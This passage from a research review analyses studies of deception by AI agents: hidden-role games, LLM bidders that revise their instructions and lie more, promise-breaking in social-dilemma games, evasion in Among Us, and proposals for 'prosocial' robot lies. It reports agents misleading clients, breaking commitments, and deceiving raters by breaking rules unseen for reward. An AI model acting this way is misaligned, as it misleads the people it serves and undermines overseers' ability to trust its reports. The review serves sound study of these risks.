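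A learner can protect itself more easily by making its experiments harder to copy. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (2025) considers players that vary their actions randomly. A deceiver can copy regular movements just by learning their frequency and roughly matching their timing, but it has to measure random movements as they happen. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (2025) extends the study of this manipulation to oligopolies.

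Tang and colleagues show that a learner can respond correctly to everything it observes and still end up behaving as its rival wants. They programmed the rival to deceive, so their results don't show that a learning agent would discover this deception on its own.

### Deception in hidden-role games

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes systems whose training objective explicitly includes deception from systems that develop it without such an incentive. Researchers tested both kinds in hidden-role games, where players don't know who is on their side, before language models became the usual subjects.

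*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game called Rescue the General. Four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red player tries to find and kill the general, and one green player harvests trees. Only the red player can see which team the others are on. Players cannot send messages, so they can mislead each other only by how they move and shoot.

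In one set of training runs, the red player received a bonus for misleading the others. The bonus was −log ρ, where ρ is the factor by which an action should change an observer's belief that the player is red. For example, if a red player would take an action 10% of the time, and the observer expects it 20% of the time from a player whose team it is unsure of, then ρ is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.69. An action that gives the red player away has a ρ above 1 and reduces the player's reward. To calculate ρ, an agent has to estimate what others believe about it, which requires the theory of mind described earlier.

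The bonus made the red player much harder to identify. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.62 to other players' true teams, compared with 0.71 when the red player had no bonus. They would have averaged 0.66 by using only the number of players on each team. But the red player's average score improved only from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale from −10 to 10.

Without the bonus, red players did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either not very useful in this game or too hard to learn. The higher scores with the bonus suggest that it was too hard to learn, since they show that a better deceptive strategy existed and that ordinary training did not find it.

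The green player became increasingly deceptive even though it never received a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red players were pretending to be green, which made blue players hostile to any player that looked green and forced the green player to hide its team to survive. If so, the green player learned to deceive because others were already doing it, even though its own goals did not conflict with anyone else's.

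Learners can also reach very different outcomes in the same game. In *Hidden Agenda* (2022), a crew has to complete tasks while an impostor tries to eliminate its members. Reinforcement learning led to three equilibria. In one the crew won mainly by finishing its tasks, in another it won mainly by voting out the impostor, and in the third the impostor won. Finding one equilibrium in such a game is therefore weak evidence of which one a new group of learners will reach. Researchers have since begun studying language models, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests them in the hidden-role game Among Us.

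### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Language models start out able to mislead people, so they don't have to discover deception by chance. They can also change their strategy without updating their parameters, by reading a record of what happened, reflecting on why they won or lost, and rewriting their own instructions.

Ying and colleagues studied this process in their Bidding Arena, where two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent has a private profile of its real skills, costs and timelines. In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly promise both, because one would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but would charge $6,500.

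An experiment runs as follows:

1. The bidders make their case to the client, which is another language model (GPT-4o). The client sees only what they say.
2. The client chooses a winner.
3. A second copy of GPT-4o, which can see the private profiles, counts the bidders' false claims.
4. One of the two bidders, bidder A, learns the result, reflects on its strategy and rewrites its instructions.

The instructions either allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves or didn't mention deception. The table shows how bidder A's results changed after one revision, when its reflection prompt gave no advice about honesty.

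| Model | Contracts won, deception allowed | Turns with a false claim, deception allowed | Contracts won, deception not mentioned | Turns with a false claim, deception not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12% → 56% | 70% → 82% | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 24% | 66% → 74% | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% → 30% | 64% → 70% | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 8% → 46% | 78% → 86% | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
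| Grok 4 | 10% → 42% | 50% → 64% | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% → 46% | 72% → 82% | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |

Every model made false claims in more of its turns after the revision, whether or not its instructions allowed deception. This is the paper's most convincing result, because the increase appeared in all twelve comparisons. Human reviewers also largely agreed with GPT-4o about which turns were deceptive.

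The rise in win rates is harder to interpret. The "before" figures match those from an earlier test in which each bidder made a single proposal. In that test, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16% for any model, although the client had instructions to choose one of them. Neither Kimi bidder won any contracts when deception was allowed. Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other contracts. If the client was rejecting both bidders, some of the later improvement may come from bids that were simply better written. A win rate of about 50% is also what two equally good bidders would average when the client has to choose one.

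Other runs, with three models and ten scenarios, added advice to the prompt for reflection. One version encouraged deception, and another told agents not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. Kimi won 90% of its contracts after the advice to deceive, but Gemini won all of its contracts after the advice to be honest.

However, this advice did not make the bidders honest. Gemini and Kimi made false claims in fewer turns, about 40%, but they made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as "rhetorical intensity" that honest bidders need to compete, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

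They also tested whether a strategy an agent developed in one scenario worked in nine others. Qwen won in all nine after advice to deceive and in 67% after advice to be honest, while unrevised agents won 11% to 22% of the time. They conclude that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does. A simpler explanation is that exaggeration works wherever nobody checks, while an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can actually offer.

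The agents' records suggest that much of the deception was intentional. When deception was allowed and the prompt for reflection gave no advice, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of its turns and Qwen in 60%. When later asked to assess themselves, these agents identified all their deceptive statements. When the prompt advised deception, Gemini identified only 67% of its deceptive statements and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception, but agents that had just been told to use deceptive tactics may have stopped counting ordinary sales talk as deception.

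### Is the bidders' deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues say that deception emerged in the arena as an evolutionarily stable strategy. By the definition given earlier, a few honest bidders should then fail to spread among deceptive ones.

If the payoff is the share of contracts won, the stable strategy could depend only on how often honest bidders beat deceptive ones. Two equally capable bidders who use the same strategy each win half of the contracts. Deception therefore resists honest newcomers if an honest bidder wins less than half of its contests against a deceptive one. Because each contract that one bidder wins is a contract the other loses, a few deceivers can then also invade an honest population. If honest bidders win more than half of these contests, honesty is the stable strategy.

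The experiment doesn't provide this number. Only bidder A revised its strategy, and its opponent wasn't honest, since unrevised bidders made at least one false claim in 84% to 98% of sessions. The researchers therefore never tested honest invaders in a deceptive population, or deceptive invaders in an honest one. They also allowed only one revision, so the results show how agents initially changed their strategies but not which strategies they would have settled on.

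A proper invasion test in the arena might well favour deception, in large part because the client believes what bidders tell it, never finds out whether the winner delivered, and never deals with the same bidder again. A bidder that promises a website in 14 days but needs 21 would normally face an angry customer and perhaps have to give a refund, but in the arena it wins the job without these consequences. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the arena may not capture the effects of reputation over time.

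Repeated contact alone may not make targets adapt. In *When Agents Lie*, models from different developers interpreted public announcements differently, and the resulting exploitation began immediately and persisted over ten rounds. Those agents received no further training, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have learned from more experience.

### Changing what training rewards

If agents deceive because it earns reward, changing the reward should change how much they deceive. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports strong evidence for this, although it studies agents that mislead the people rating them rather than agents in a social dilemma. Human raters rarely read everything an agent does, so an agent can break a rule unseen and still get credit for the result. Training for task success under these conditions raised the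 rate of deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks.

A different method of evaluation brought the rate close to zero in the same tasks. In two of them, online shopping and answering questions by searching, agents trained with it also succeeded more often without using forbidden tools than agents trained with any alternative method. In the third, a role-playing task, the agent always confessed its errors and received low scores for it, so a developer who selected agents by those scores would have rejected the honest agent.

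*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) applies a similar idea to conversations between agents, including negotiations. Models deceived their partners to some degree even under ordinary prompts, and telling them to be truthful did not consistently reduce deception. Training that penalised them for leaving the partner with false beliefs was more effective. This penalty requires knowing both the truth and what the partner believes, which is feasible in a negotiation game where researchers assign each agent's preferences, but much harder when agents negotiate over real contracts.

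## Language-model agents that make and break promises

Several experiments from 2026 compare what language-model agents announced with what they did, which is easier than measuring what a negotiating partner believes. These agents follow fixed instructions, unlike the bidders that rewrote theirs after a contest, so the results describe how particular models play particular games, not how competition would change them.

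### Announcements that the models did not choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games for three to five players. Each model read the rules, an announcement in its own name and the other players' announcements, and then privately chose its real action. The announcements bound nobody, and the prompt told the model to maximise its own payout. These were the games:

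- *Public goods*: each player has five tokens and pays any number into a pool, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally.
- *Diner's dilemma*: the players split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish.
- *Fishing*: each player catches up to five fish, but if the total exceeds three per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.
- *Volunteer's dilemma*: volunteers earn 0 and everyone else earns 1, but if nobody volunteers, every player loses 5.
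- *Weakest link*: each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own.
- *El Farol*: going to a bar earns 10 if fewer than half of the players go and loses 5 otherwise, while staying home earns 0.

For each combination of announcements, Shi and colleagues calculate a *deception incentive*:

Γᵢ = max uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is agent i's payoff, aᵢ is its announced action, a₋ᵢ are the actions the others announced, and the maximum is over every action a′ available to the agent. The incentive is the most an agent can gain by breaking its announcement while everyone else keeps theirs. In a public goods game with groups of three, each token an agent contributes returns half a token to it, so an agent that announces a contribution of four tokens has an incentive of 2.

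The researchers then sort deviations by their effect on the agent and on the group. The last column shows how often the models made each kind of deviation when it was available.

| Kind of deviation | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not rise | rises | 27.7% |
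| Sabotaging | does not rise | does not rise | 19.3% |

In one example from the fishing game, three players share a lake that can support a catch of nine fish. The agent has announced a catch of two, and the other two players have each announced four.

| Agent's actual catch | Total catch | Agent's payoff | Payoff of each other player | Kind of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | Altruistic |
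| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | Win-win |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | 0 | 0 | No effect on anyone |

The deception incentive is 1, and the agent gets it only by saving the lake for everyone. Few people would object to a broken promise of this kind. Some win-win deviations benefit only the agent. For example, an agent that backs out of volunteering because someone else will do it gains 1, and the deviation counts as win-win because the group still avoids disaster.

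The selfish figure in the table of opportunities is low partly because of how the games work, although Shi and colleagues read it as a sign that models prefer deviations that leave the group unharmed. Suppose an agent in the weakest link game has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 2. Keeping its word earns −4, lowering its effort to 2 earns 2 (win-win), and lowering it to 1 earns 1 (selfish). A model that simply maximises its payoff chooses 2, so it passes up a selfish opportunity without showing any restraint. In public goods and the diner's dilemma, where every profitable deviation is selfish, the models took roughly 70% of the opportunities, judging by the published rates.

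### How much a 56.6% deviation rate means

The models acted differently from what they had announced 56.6% of the time, averaged over all models and games. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models received every possible announcement equally often. An agent that ignored its announcement would therefore match it by chance half the time in the three games with two actions, and one time in six in the three games with six actions. It would deviate 50% and 83.3% of the time, respectively, which gives an average baseline of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's deviation rate was exactly 66.7%, and only Gemini's was higher. The other seven models kept to their announcements more often than the baseline agent would. The baseline is the same for any number of players, which may be why the rates hardly changed with group size.

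Behavior varied widely among the models around this average. In the public goods game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in nearly every case, whatever they had announced, while Qwen3-30B always contributed exactly what it had announced. Llama-3.3-70B was unusual in the diner's dilemma because it ordered the cheap dish whenever it had announced the expensive one, which cost it money and saved the others money.

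Shi and colleagues also asked whether the models recognised that they were breaking a promise. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the explanation that accompanied each deviation from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning, for example about the privacy of the choice). Of 20,428 deviations, 54% scored 1 or 2, meaning that the explanation did not acknowledge departing from the announcement. The researchers conclude that the models typically break promises because they pursue payoffs without reflection, not because they deliberately deceive.

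That conclusion fits some models much better than others. Scores of 1 and 2 made up 89% of the total for GPT-5-nano but only 21% for Qwen3-235B, and they were a majority for just four of the nine models. The researchers also asked for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the conflict without mentioning it. Some explanations that did mention the announcement were also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once explained that it had announced a catch of zero to encourage the others to catch more, but the researchers had written the announcement.

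The models may not have lied at all, because they had not made the announcements themselves. They also could not deceive anyone, because each test involved a single model and the "other players" were only numbers in its prompt. The model was like an employee who learns that a manager has promised something in the employee's name. The employee may have a duty to keep the promise, but breaking it would not be lying. The experiment therefore measures only whether models break commitments made for them.

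Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably also break their own. This is not obvious, because an agent that writes its own announcement can avoid breaking its commitment by announcing what it already intends to do.

### Agents that write their own announcements

*When Agents Lie*, a companion study, tests this in the same six games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, with four steps in each round:

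1. Each agent privately stated which action it planned to take and what it would announce.
2. The agents made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.
4. Each agent saw what everyone had done and gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, which it saw again when planning the next round.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each of the 126 combinations of game and group was run 20 times, producing about 126,000 agent-rounds. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

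| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The rate of broken promises ranged from 0% for Claude to 98.6% for Llama, although the researchers write that a single model spanned this range. Each model still varied a great deal across games. Claude, for example, kept its word in all 1,000 agent-rounds of the weakest link game but broke it most of the time in the volunteer's dilemma.

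In about 79% of the broken commitments in these same-model groups, the agent's announcement already differed from its private plan. The proportion was close to 100% for GPT and Llama in the diner's dilemma, but only 4.5% for GPT in the volunteer's dilemma. The researchers call the remaining deviations impulsive, although many may have been sensible reactions. For example, an agent can honestly announce that it plans to volunteer, then back out after hearing another agent volunteer too.

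This is much better evidence of lying than the assigned announcements could give, but the procedure may exaggerate how readily the models lie. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would tell the others, which invites the model to consider giving different answers. The prompt for the final choice then repeated the private plan, which makes the agent more likely to follow it. The plan is also generated text, so it has the usual limits as evidence of intent.

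### Four patterns over ten rounds

The rates of commitment breaking changed over time in four ways:

- **They stayed high.** GPT remained between 90% and 100% in the diner's dilemma, as did Llama in El Farol.
- **They fell quickly.** Claude went from 100% to 6% after one round of the diner's dilemma, then stayed between 12% and 28%. In public goods, GPT fell from 97% to 11% within five rounds.
- **They fell slowly.** Claude dropped from 95% to 41% in fishing, and Llama from 72% to 10% in the weakest link game.
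- **They rose.** GPT went from 10% to between 31% and 38% in the later rounds of the volunteer's dilemma.

The published prompts never give the number of rounds, so the agents had no obvious way to know which round was last. The argument that cooperation unravels backwards from a known final round therefore doesn't apply, and broken promises did not surge at the end.

A falling rate did not necessarily mean that agents were learning to cooperate. In the diner's dilemma, the expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while the cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. Each agent earns 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one. Claude's groups stopped saying they would order the cheap dish but kept ordering the expensive one, and they earned 2.00 in almost every round.

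The public goods results can be read the same way, because the average payoff equals 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT's groups averaged 5.03 in the last round, so their members were contributing about 0.06 tokens each, and said so. Claude's groups learned to cooperate to some degree. Their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which corresponds to an average contribution of about 2.1 out of five tokens.

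A high rate of lying also doesn't necessarily mean that deception was working. GPT's agents kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but their trust scores averaged 1.17, where 1 means that the other agent will definitely defect or lie. They lied for ten rounds but hardly deceived anyone, because their partners did not believe them. This looks like the babbling equilibrium described earlier.

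### Announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one

Groups of Llama agents broke their announcements just as often in the diner's dilemma, but did much better. The agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 on average, almost the maximum that all five can earn together. In 98% of agent-rounds, the agent's private plan already included announcing one dish and ordering the other.

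The payoffs don't explain what looks like clever coordination through lies. An agent that switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains 5 points of enjoyment and pays a fifth of the extra 6 on the bill, so it is 3.8 better off whatever the others order. A selfish agent would therefore have no reason to order the cheap dish, whether or not it believed the others' announcements.

Llama's behaviour in El Farol suggests a simpler explanation. Its agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so the bar was empty and everyone earned about 0, although two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each. In both games the agents announced the self-interested action and took the modest one. This habit happens to produce the best group outcome in the diner's dilemma but a poor one in El Farol.

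The researchers rightly draw a narrower conclusion from the diner's dilemma, that the rate of broken announcements does not show how well a group does. GPT's agents broke 97% of their announcements and all defected, while Llama's broke 98% and all cooperated. Trust scores did not indicate cooperation either, since Llama's agents gave one another an average of 1.07 even though they treated one another as well as the game allows.

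### When different models share a table

Llama agents did well only in groups made up entirely of Llama agents. The next table shows average payoffs in the diner's dilemma when one agent ran on a different model from the other four. Each cell gives the average payoff when the lone agent announced first, followed by the average when it announced last.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Average payoff of the others |
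|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 / 0.23 | 2.37 / 2.68 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 / −0.10 | 2.62 / 2.67 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 / 6.31 | 2.60 / 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 / 5.54 | 1.95 / 1.98 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |

According to *When Agents Lie*, these lasting gaps arise because Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. On this account, announcing last hurts Llama because it has received more misleading announcements by the time it makes its own.

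The study's figures fit this account poorly. The payoffs show how often each agent ordered each dish, because an agent with the expensive dish always ends up exactly 5 points ahead of one with the cheap dish at the same table. When the lone Llama announced first among GPT agents, the GPT agents announced the cheap dish in about 79% of their turns, and Llama ordered it about 31% of the time. Among Claude agents, which announced the cheap dish in only about 14% of their turns, Llama ordered it about 52% of the time. If Llama trusted announcements, it should have ordered the cheap dish more often among the GPT agents. In all-Llama groups, too, the agents ordered the cheap dish after hearing the others announce the expensive one. It seems more likely that Llama is more willing to order the cheap dish for reasons that have little to do with what the other agents announce.

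Large payoff gaps can also occur without exploitation. In El Farol, a lone Claude that announced last earned 8.55 while the four Llamas earned 0.04 each, but the Llamas lost nothing from its presence because they were staying home anyway.

These mixed groups are better evidence of stability than the ten-round records. A strategy can persist for ten rounds because nobody in the group tries an alternative, whereas putting one agent among four of a different model is a rough test of evolutionary stability. GPT and Claude each do better than Llama, both as the lone agent among Llamas and as the majority around a lone Llama. If agents copied whichever model earned more, Llama's strategy would disappear.

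Two Llamas among three GPT agents averaged 4.38 against 1.53, which reverses the result for a single Llama. The reversal may be an error, because some of the figures for groups with two newcomers look mislabelled. In fishing, for example, GPT broke more commitments than Llama in every other comparison, but the published rates for groups of two GPTs and three Llamas are 16% for GPT and 92% for Llama.

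Even a clear result would show that ordering the expensive dish resists invasion, not that deception does. The newcomer's advantage comes from its order, and its announcement matters only if it changes what the others order. Testing deception itself would require comparing agents that order the same dish but make different announcements. The groups of GPT and Claude agents come close, because every member ordered the expensive dish. When one GPT agent played with four Claude agents, announcements were false in 21% of its turns and 10% of theirs, and every agent earned 2.00. Lying neither helped nor hurt, so imitation would neither spread it nor remove it, and its frequency could change only through random drift.

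### False declarations in a longer conflict

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, put 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a game with more room for retaliation and collective loss than the ten-round restaurant game. The agents built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns. Each agent had about five neighbours on average. It could attack one of them and seize industry if that neighbour had a smaller army. Polluting industry and unchecked armies used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers deceived the agents by telling them that clean industry could regenerate the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage.

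In most versions of the game, agents could declare to their neighbours whom they would attack on the next turn, or that they would attack nobody. Comparing about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did next, Bhandary and colleagues found that 44% were false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it said that lying was allowed. They distinguish three kinds of false declaration:

- A *bluff* threatens an attack that never comes.
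- A *diversion* names one target, and the agent then attacks another.
- A *backstab* promises peace, and the agent then attacks.

Allowing agents to lie raised diversions from 17% to 34% of all declarations and raised bluffs by a smaller amount. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2% in all conditions.

The 44% may include many honest changes of plan. Agents declared an attack one turn ahead, and by the next turn the target might have built a larger army or a better target might have appeared. The researchers did not record private plans, so they could not separate a lie from a change of mind. GPT-5-mini also matched its assigned announcements no more often than an agent that ignored them, so it may have treated each turn as a fresh decision here too, even though the prompt reminded it of its last declaration. The increase to 65% is stronger evidence of deliberate lying, because permission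 to lie gives an agent no new reason to change its target.

Of the three kinds, only the backstab is a false promise to cooperate, the sort of lie that matters most in social dilemmas. Backstabs were rare, but the percentages are shares of all declarations, including threats. If agents seldom promised peace, they could have broken a large proportion of those promises and the figure would still be below 2%.

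In some versions, agents also saw how truthful each neighbour's past declarations had been. This left the overall rate of false declarations about the same but made backstabs rarer. It had a larger effect on the biosphere, raising the share that remained at the end from 40% to 54% when the prompt did not mention lying, and from 46% to 61% when it allowed lying. The share of games that ended in extinction fell from 13% to zero. The published percentages are consistent with about 30 games with this memory and 30 without it, which would mean four fewer extinctions.

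In theory, having a reputation to protect should also make agents more truthful. The models in *CoopEval* used records of past behaviour poorly. Bhandary and colleagues' agents seem to have benefited from theirs, but not by becoming more truthful. In *When Agents Lie*, the agents carried trust scores from round to round. They broke their commitments less often in some games, continued to break them often in others, and broke them more often in one.

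Declarations affected the group even though many were false. The comparison below averages over the versions with and without memory, and with and without permission to lie.

| | No declarations | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in extinction | 40% | 7% |
| Biosphere left at the end | 26% | 42% |
| Agents that survived | 65% | 35% |
| Attacks per game | 303 | 334 |

With declarations, more games avoided extinction but fewer agents lived to the end. The biosphere may have benefited partly because fewer agents were left to consume it.

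Agents also survived more often when they were allowed to lie. Their survival rate rose from 26% to 40% without the record of past honesty, and from 32% to 47% with it. Attacks were also more common in the games that allowed lying, which counts against the explanation that bluffing helped agents survive by deterring attacks. The experiment does not establish why more agents survived.

Telling agents how much of the biosphere remained did not make them more honest either. False declarations stayed between 65% and 70%, with fewer diversions and more bluffs. When the biosphere started out large, informed agents preserved less of it (57% instead of 73%), perhaps because they could see there was plenty left. The paper's detailed results support this finding, although its abstract reports the opposite effect.

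### Evasion in Among Us

In all these games, an agent announces an action, and anyone can later check whether the agent followed through. Much deception is vaguer. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* examines this vaguer kind in a text version of Among Us, a game in which a few hidden impostors kill crewmates. The crewmates try to finish their tasks or identify the impostors. After a player finds a body, the survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject. The researchers ran 1,100 games with four to eight players each, all using Llama 3.2, a model from 2024.

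Google's Gemini sorted the deceptive statements into three types. *Falsification* states something the speaker knows to be false, *concealment* leaves out something relevant, and *equivocation* misleads with vague language that is technically true. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were too incomplete to classify. An impostor was far more likely to be vague, saying for example that it had been somewhere near the storage room and had not really seen anything, than to invent an alibi.

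The researchers suggest that training penalises outright falsehoods more than vagueness, making evasion the safer way to mislead. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models with different training. The classification may also count ordinary vagueness as deception, since equivocation was the most common type among crewmates too, and they had no secret role to hide. About 98% of what the agents said was a directive, such as a suggestion to check a particular room, so even honest players gave very little information.

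Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, which give agents more chances to speak and therefore to be vague.

None of the three types of deception predicted who won. The odds ratio for equivocation was 1.00, meaning that additional evasive statements left the odds of winning unchanged. The number of impostors mattered far more, and crews did better when they ejected players, regardless of how much they had talked beforehand. If voters paid little attention to what others told them, even a skilful lie could not have changed the result, so the lack of an advantage may reflect inattentive voters as much as unskilled liars. Among agents like these, players that copied the winners would have no reason to become more or less evasive, but a population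 of more attentive models could reward or punish evasion in ways these games did not.

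## Deception meant to benefit others: proposals and objections

Some broken promises in the experiments above helped the group, as when an agent caught fewer fish than it had announced and saved the lake. Several researchers have asked whether AI agents should sometimes deliberately mislead people or other agents to help them in this way. A *prosocial lie* is a lie that leaves others, or the whole group, better off.

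### Who proposes it

The idea that AI agents might deceive to benefit others predates language models. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, trace it to Cristiano Castelfranchi, who argued more than twenty years earlier that computers would necessarily come to deceive people and each other, sometimes for good ends. He distinguished between an agent deceiving others on its user's behalf, deceiving on its own initiative, and deceiving its own user.

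Later proposals cover all three. In 2013, Adar, Tan and Teevan wrote about "benevolent deception" in interface design, which misleads users for their own good. A progress bar that moves smoothly while the computer works in bursts would be a mild example. In such cases the designer, not the software, decides to deceive. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that knows its user well enough to tell white lies that make the user eat healthily. Borenstein and Arkin suggest that robots could use deception to nudge people into treating each other better. Isaac and Bridewell argue that an ethical machine should judge each deception by its consequences and the norms of the setting, instead of following a fixed ban. To do this, it must be able to tell prosocial goals from malicious ones.

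Sarkadi (2018), in *Deception*, proposed studying both the risks and the benefits of deception by letting deceptive agents interact with agents that detect it, in settings partly inspired by historical cases. The population models that followed, including the public goods game and the Deceiver's Game, mostly concern the risks.

These proposals differ in who benefits. The diet assistant's lie is meant to help the person it deceives. A lie between teammates may help the whole team, including the teammate who is deceived. A lawyer's agent that misleads the other side helps only its client, so its deception is prosocial only in a loose sense.

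### How a planning system produces a helpful lie

The most detailed technical account comes from research on robots that work with people. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One of them, say a robot, takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. Its human teammate has only the original blueprint and asks why. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, explain how such a robot could find an answer:

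1. The robot chooses a plan using its own model of the building.
2. It estimates what its teammate believes, and finds that the plan looks unreasonable given those beliefs.
3. It searches for a small set of changes to the teammate's beliefs that would make the plan look like the best one.
4. An honest robot considers only changes that its own model supports. A robot that may lie considers any change.

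An honest explanation of the robot's route lists every pile of rubble. The robot can give a shorter explanation of the whole route by falsely saying that the door on the left is blocked.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the fourth step gives a liar many more possibilities to search, so telling the truth may take less computation. One way to narrow the search is to allow only lies by omission, which remove facts from the teammate's understanding without adding false ones.

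Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe two other ways to mislead a teammate for the team's benefit. In *belief shaping*, one searcher falsely reports that an area is already clear, which steers the other to a different part of the building. In the other, a searcher without a key blocks the teammate's path. The teammate, without knowing why, has to take a longer route and unlock a door that both can then use.

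In all three, the justification is that communication is limited and the team does better. But the benefit of the lie is only what it adds to the best honest message. "Please take the right side" is about as short as "this area is clear", and it doesn't leave the teammate believing that unsearched rooms have been checked. "Rubble blocks the direct routes" would explain the detour without inventing a blocked door. The lie still has an advantage if the teammate would refuse an honest request or want to discuss it, but then the robot is overriding a disagreement as well as saving time.

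### When the agent may be wrong

Sreedharan and colleagues also ask how a designer could guarantee that a lie helps. The robot's sensor may be faulty, the situation may have changed, or the robot may have overlooked something. They expect people to be much more critical of a teammate that lied than of one that made an honest mistake.

Suppose a lie improves the team's result by 2 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it goes wrong, the teammate discovers it, and the team loses 30 because the teammate no longer trusts the robot. The expected effect is

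0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2

so the robot should not lie. A robot that left trust out of the calculation would value the same lie at +1.8.

The lie is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 2/32, or 6.25%. A robot that puts the chance at 5% when it is really 10% would expect to gain 0.4, so it would tell the lie. Such errors are likely to be common among the lies robots choose to tell, because a lie looks most attractive when the robot has underestimated its risk.

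The danger is easier to see when the robot lies repeatedly. After seven such lies, the chance that at least one has failed is 52%. On average, a robot that keeps lying until its first failure succeeds nine times, gaining 18 in total, and then loses 30.

The calculation changes again if people who catch one robot lying lose trust in all robots of that kind. Suppose 100 robots share the loss of 30 equally, so that each bears 0.3. A robot that lies then expects to gain 1.8 − 0.03 = 1.77, while the group still loses 1.2. If all 100 lie, each gains 1.8 from its own lie but loses 3 from all the lies combined, ending up 1.2 worse off. Well-meant lying is then itself a social dilemma, with public trust as the shared resource.

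### What people say they would accept

Chakraborti and Kambhampati presented their three scenarios to 147 people recruited online. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, a second judged a robot that misled a human, and a third imagined misleading a robot. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale, then rated it again assuming the teammate would probably find out.

People were divided over belief shaping, with few in between, and the prospect of discovery made little difference. More people approved of white lies, including about 60% of those with a robot teammate, but in the other two groups approval disappeared once discovery was likely. In all the scenarios, people judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so, but they were more willing to mislead a robot than a human.

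The questions stated that the deception improved the team's performance, so participants did not have to consider that it might fail. Nobody answered from the perspective of the person being deceived. The question about blocking the path also described this as providing "untrue information", although the scenario involved no message.

Sarkadi, Mei and Awad included the victim's point of view. They recruited 810 people in the United States, of whom 424 completed the survey and passed its attention checks. Each participant read five stories about a deceptive secretary, marketing expert, lawyer, drug company spokesperson or government spokesperson. The six groups of participants differed in whether the deceiver was a human or an AI system, and in whether the deception benefited the participant, was aimed at the participant, or involved only other people.

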